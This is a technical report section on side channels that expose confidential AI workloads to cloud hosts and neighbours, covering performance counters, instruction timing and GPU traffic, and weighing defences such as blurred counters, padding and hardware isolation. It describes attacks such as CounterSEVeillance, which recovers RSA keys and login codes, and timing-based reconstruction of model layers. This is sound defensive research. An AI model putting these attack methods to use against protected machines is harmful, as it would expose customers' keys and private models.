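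AMD let the host keep reading the counters of machines protected by its SEV-SNP system. According to Gast and colleagues, AMD considers a customer's data secret, but usually not the code. AMD therefore declared fingerprinting through performance counters out of scope and left customers to protect sensitive code themselves, for example by writing it to follow the same path whatever the secret is.

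This division between code and data works poorly for AI services. A model's architecture determines which kernels run, so an observer who learns what code ran also learns part of what the owner of a private model wants to hide. AMD's position is easier to defend for a model that anyone can download, although a customer may still want to hide which model it uses.

Under Intel's policy, operators lose a source of data for load-balancing and billing, and find it harder to notice a customer who attacks others from inside a protected machine. *TEEcorrelate* notes that researchers have hidden attacks inside SGX enclaves, and that Cloudflare uses seven performance counters to detect attacks on one of its unprotected services.

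Neither company's protection covers counters that several cores share, such as those for the third-level cache. These counters combine the activity of every virtual machine on the processor. But the host decides where each machine runs, so it could move all but one customer's machines elsewhere and attribute nearly all the remaining activity to that customer.

### How a host recovered secrets from AMD's counters

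Gast and colleagues showed that counters can reveal a program's secrets as well as its code, contrary to AMD's assumption. In their attack, CounterSEVeillance, the host interrupts the protected machine after almost every instruction and reads the counters each time. Programs often choose between two paths based on a secret, and one counter records whether the program jumped to a different place in its code. The host can match these readings to a copy of the program to work out each choice and therefore the secret behind it.

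The attack worked on a fully updated AMD server processor. It needed only one digital signature to recover a complete 4,096-bit RSA private key, the kind a server can use to prove its identity. It succeeded with all ten test keys and took about seven minutes for each.

Gast and colleagues also attacked a library that checks six-digit login codes. The library compares a code one digit at a time and stops at the first mistake, so an attacker can tell from the counters how many digits of a guess are right. The attacker needed 31 guesses on average instead of about 500,000, and found all 50 test codes within the 30 seconds before each expired. A related attack recovered the long-term secret that generates the codes in 74 of 86 attempts, each in less than a second.

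The last target was HQC, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. The counters showed how long the processor spent on divisions, which depends on the numbers involved. The host could distinguish two kinds of encrypted message in 398 of 400 runs, which is enough to recover the secret key with known methods.

The attack wouldn't recover a typical neural network's weights or prompts, but an AI service also runs ordinary software that handles logins and encryption keys. An attacker who stole its private key might be able to impersonate the service to its customers. Gast and colleagues estimate that checking all the software in one virtual machine for such leaks could take decades of work.

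The researchers reported the attack to AMD in April 2024, and AMD confirmed it the following month. AMD planned to swap the counters' contents, much as Intel does. The researchers' two generations of processor didn't have this feature, but AMD has since introduced it. Customers therefore need to know which processor a provider uses and whether the feature is on.

A protected machine may also be able to detect the attack. Interrupting a program after every instruction made a signature that normally takes a fraction of a second take seven minutes. AMD offers protected machines a clock that the host can't alter, and Gast and colleagues suggest that software inside the machine use this clock to watch for unusually frequent interruptions.

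### Timing can reveal layers when the counters are off

A host that can't read the counters can still measure how long each instruction takes. In *DNN Latency Sequencing* (presented in February 2026), Park, Kong and colleagues did this to neural networks running inside Intel SGX enclaves. A single instruction's time reveals almost nothing because many instructions take about the same time, but long sequences of times showed which functions of the AI library ran and in what order.

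The researchers then used these functions to reconstruct the layers. They recovered architectures with 97.3% accuracy for models built with Darknet, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime. For Darknet, they identified the number of layers, their types and several of their settings from the sequence of functions alone, with 99.2% accuracy. Recovering other settings required examining the code within each function, and accuracy averaged 90.9%.

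The attacker needs control of the operating system, a copy of the AI library the victim uses, and a way to send requests to the model. A malicious provider would often have all of these if the library is open source. The attack doesn't directly apply to models on a GPU, because it relies on interrupting a CPU after each instruction.

Intel has tried to prevent this kind of stepping in TDX. When the processor detects signs of stepping, it runs a random number of further instructions before returning control to the host. *TEEcorrelate* reports that researchers got around an early version of this defence and that Intel has fixed only part of the problem.

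### Counters that keep totals but blur single events

*TEEcorrelate* proposes a compromise between AMD's open counters and Intel's hidden ones. With its recommended settings, it would work like this:

1. Before a protected machine starts, the provider and the customer agree on how coarse and how inexact the counts will be. These settings appear in the attestation report, and nobody can change them afterwards.
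2. The processor counts events as usual but keeps the results where the host can't read them. The host gets a new count only after the machine has completed a million instructions.
3. If the host interrupts the machine, the processor makes this waiting period longer. Otherwise the host could fill most of the million instructions with interrupt-handling code whose counts it already knows, and subtract them.
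4. At the end of the period, the processor adds a random error to the true total. The error is usually small and never exceeds 1,024 in either direction.
5. If the result is lower than the last published count, the processor publishes the old count again, so the counter never runs backwards.

Suppose the reported total can never decrease. If the true total is 50,000 and the random error is 300, the host sees 50,300. In the next period, the true total either stays at 50,000 or rises to 50,001, depending on a secret. If the new error is −200, the noisy total is 49,800 or 49,801. Both are below the last reported value, so the host sees 50,300 again in either case and learns nothing about that one event.

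The errors don't accumulate, because the processor applies each one to the true total. After a billion events, the published count is still within 1,024 of the true total. This is accurate enough for accounting and load-balancing. One load-balancing method, for example, looks for more than 1,500 cache misses per millisecond. Attack detectors typically take a reading every 50 or 100 milliseconds. In the worst case, an operator would notice a sudden jump less than a millisecond late.

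To tell whether a count rose by one, an attacker has to repeat the measurement about 166,000 times, and would still be wrong in about one case in five. Doubling the size of the error quadruples the number of repetitions. The researchers calculated how long the four CounterSEVeillance attacks would then take.

| Secret | With ordinary counters | With blurred counters |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code | 18 seconds | 35 days |
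| Secret that generates the codes | 0.6 seconds | 285 days |
| RSA private key | 7 minutes | 825 days |
| HQC secret key | 6 minutes | 27 days |

A login code expires long before the attack could finish. Some encryption keys stay in use for years, so an 825-day attack is possible in principle, but the host would have to interrupt the machine almost constantly for that long without anyone noticing. The calculations also assume an attacker who knows everything about the machine except the secret and makes no measurement errors, so a real attack should take longer.

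At the end of each period, the processor would need about 954 clock cycles to blur six counters, which would add at most 0.09% to the running time. These figures are estimated from the speed of individual instructions, because the design requires changes to the processor and exists only as a simulation.

*TEEcorrelate* would protect an AI service's keys and passwords but not its model's identity, and it would do little to hide what the model is doing. The researchers acknowledge that it protects poorly when a secret changes a count by a large amount. In Hadad and Guri's tests, a model's cache misses differed by hundreds of millions between kinds of image, so an error of 1,024 would be too small to hide the difference. The design also doesn't cover GPUs or the counters that several cores share.

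### Slower and rounder readings

A simpler defence is to limit how often software can read a counter, or to round the counter's value. The researchers behind the first GPU counter attacks, published in 2018, tested this on a related leak. An interface reported how much GPU memory was free, and a spy program could query it about 16,000 times a second. Their classifier used the changes in free memory to identify which of 50 websites a browser was displaying. They retrained the classifier for each restriction, as a determined attacker would.

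| Restriction | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | About 90% |
| Strictest limits on how often software can read the value | About 40% |
| Values rounded to steps of 8 MB | About 7% |
| Steps of 4 MB, combined with slower readings | About 4% |

Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, so the last two restrictions removed nearly all the signal. Rounding worked well because browsers often request small pieces of memory, some only 128 KB. The researchers expected similar limits to work for performance counters but didn't test any.

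A large language model would need much coarser rounding, since rounding to 8 MB changes a reading of 140 GB by less than 0.01%. A model with 65 billion 16-bit weights reads about 10 GB less per forward pass than one with 70 billion, so only rounding to multiples of well over 10 GB would usually hide the difference. Rounding also loses its effect over time if the counter keeps a running total. An observer who compares the totals at the start and end of an hour gets an almost exact average, even if the service's speed varied during that hour.

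Less frequent readings are more useful for hiding individual requests. On all but the quietest services, one-minute averages would merge an answer that takes several seconds with other requests, while still showing the daily pattern of demand.

Operators need different levels of detail for different purposes. Capacity planning can use averages over minutes, and billing can use a total for the whole job, but an attack detector needs many readings per second. A provider could process the frequent readings automatically, then discard them and store only the averages. An intruder who broke into the stored data would then learn much less about any customer.

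### Padding or reshaping the model's traffic

The owner of a model can also disguise its memory traffic without the provider's help. The most direct way is padding, which means reading extra data so that different models produce the same volume of traffic. Padding doesn't change the model's answers, but it slows text generation, where memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck.

An operator could pad each model's reads up to the next size in a fixed series between 8 GB and 140 GB. If model sizes are spread evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, the amount of extra data read depends on the gap between the fixed sizes.

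| Gap between sizes | Average extra traffic | Number of sizes an observer can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 30 |
| Double | 44% | About 4 |
| One size for everything | A 35 GB model reads four times as much | 1 |

A 5% overhead may be acceptable, but with 30 sizes and 20 candidate models, an observer could still identify many of the models. Using only four sizes would give much better protection, but few commercial services would accept the overhead. These figures are simple calculations that cover only the total volume. An observer with readings for each kernel could still recognise a model by the order of its layers.

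Random noise adds less overhead than padding but is easier for an attacker to overcome. DeepSniffer's error rate was only 16% with noise of up to 30%. A memory-intensive background program reduced the accuracy of Patwari and colleagues' classifier almost to that of guessing, but such a program would also slow the victim down.

Researchers have also proposed running extra instructions inside confidential virtual machines to distort their CPU counter readings. *TEEcorrelate* argues that this slows the machine down and makes the readings less useful to the provider. A host that reads the counters after every instruction can also recognise the extra instructions and ignore them.

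Padding adds far less overhead on links between GPUs, which often have spare capacity. The 70-billion-weight model, split by layers across two GPUs, sends about 82 MB per second over the link at its peak of 5,000 tokens per second. The operator could send data at that rate all day, adding dummy data when demand is lower, to hide the service's usage pattern from anyone who counts the link's bytes. This would use only 0.3% of a single V100 connection's capacity. Someone who could also measure power or memory writes would still see when demand is low.

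Some changes to the traffic add no overhead, because developers already make them for speed. Fusing layers, for example, makes an unknown network harder to reconstruct, but it gives little protection to a public model running on public software, since an observer can record the fused version too.

### Separating customers' hardware

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the leaks that arise inside it, whether an attacker uses counters or a clock. This is expensive because a small model may leave most of the GPU idle. Splitting a GPU into partitions wastes less hardware, but *PAGE404* identified language models from a neighbouring partition.

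Customers with separate GPUs can still affect each other through the rest of the server. Counters leaked traffic between virtual machines through a shared NVLink connection on Google's cloud, and Song and colleagues measured a neighbour's activity through main memory. On servers with two processors, a provider could reduce the second leak fairly easily by assigning the two customers to different processors, because the leak almost disappeared when observer and victim used different memory controllers.

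Renting the entire server means no other customers share it, but a company that needs one GPU may have to pay for eight. It also doesn't limit what the provider can measure.

### Counters that detect tampering

Future AI chips may contain counters that reveal much more than today's. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes counters that record statistics about the output of every layer, such as the share of zeros and how widely the values are spread. These would help detect an attacker who alters a model by flipping individual bits in its stored weights. In one earlier experiment, such an attack flipped 13 of 93 million bits and cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%.

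A small detector on the chip compares the statistics with those of the untouched model. It detected up to 98% of attacks on image models and 74% to 95% of those on language models. The system can then find the affected layers and reset suspicious weights, which restored nearly all of the image models' accuracy but only part of the language models' accuracy. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the hardware would increase energy use by less than 3% and make a model about 10% slower, or about 6% with a less demanding setting.

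The counters reportedly aren't exposed to bit flips in the way that weights are, but their readings would also have to stay secret. The readings would show an observer where each layer begins and ends, which ordinary telemetry blurs. They might also reveal something about the prompt, since a layer's output depends on it. Because the detector is on the chip, a manufacturer could keep the readings there and send the operator only an alarm.

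### Which defence works against which observer

No single defence covers every observer, and some information remains visible even with the best one available.

| Observer | Defences that help | What the observer can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's program on the same GPU | Whole-GPU allocation; blocking the counters helps less, because a clock can often replace them | Nothing from the GPU itself, but possibly some activity through the rest of the server |
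| Neighbour with a separate GPU on the same server | Links that belong to one customer, counter restrictions that customers can't undo, separate memory controllers or a whole server | With a whole server, nothing from that server's hardware |
| Provider that hosts an ordinary virtual machine | Contracts and internal controls; padding for some traffic | Potentially everything, since the host can read the machine's memory |
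| Provider that hosts a confidential virtual machine with a GPU in full-protection mode | Disabled GPU counters, hidden or blurred CPU counters, and an attestation report to check the GPU's settings | Size and timing of encrypted transfers, power draw, network traffic and totals that CPU cores share |
| Malicious host that interrupts a confidential machine after each instruction | Hidden or blurred CPU counters, code that follows the same path whatever the secret is, and a trusted clock to detect interruptions | Instruction timing, which can reveal the layers of a model that runs on the CPU |
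| Anyone who obtains stored telemetry | Longer averages, shorter storage and separate storage of customers' names | Overall demand and perhaps the approximate size of the model |
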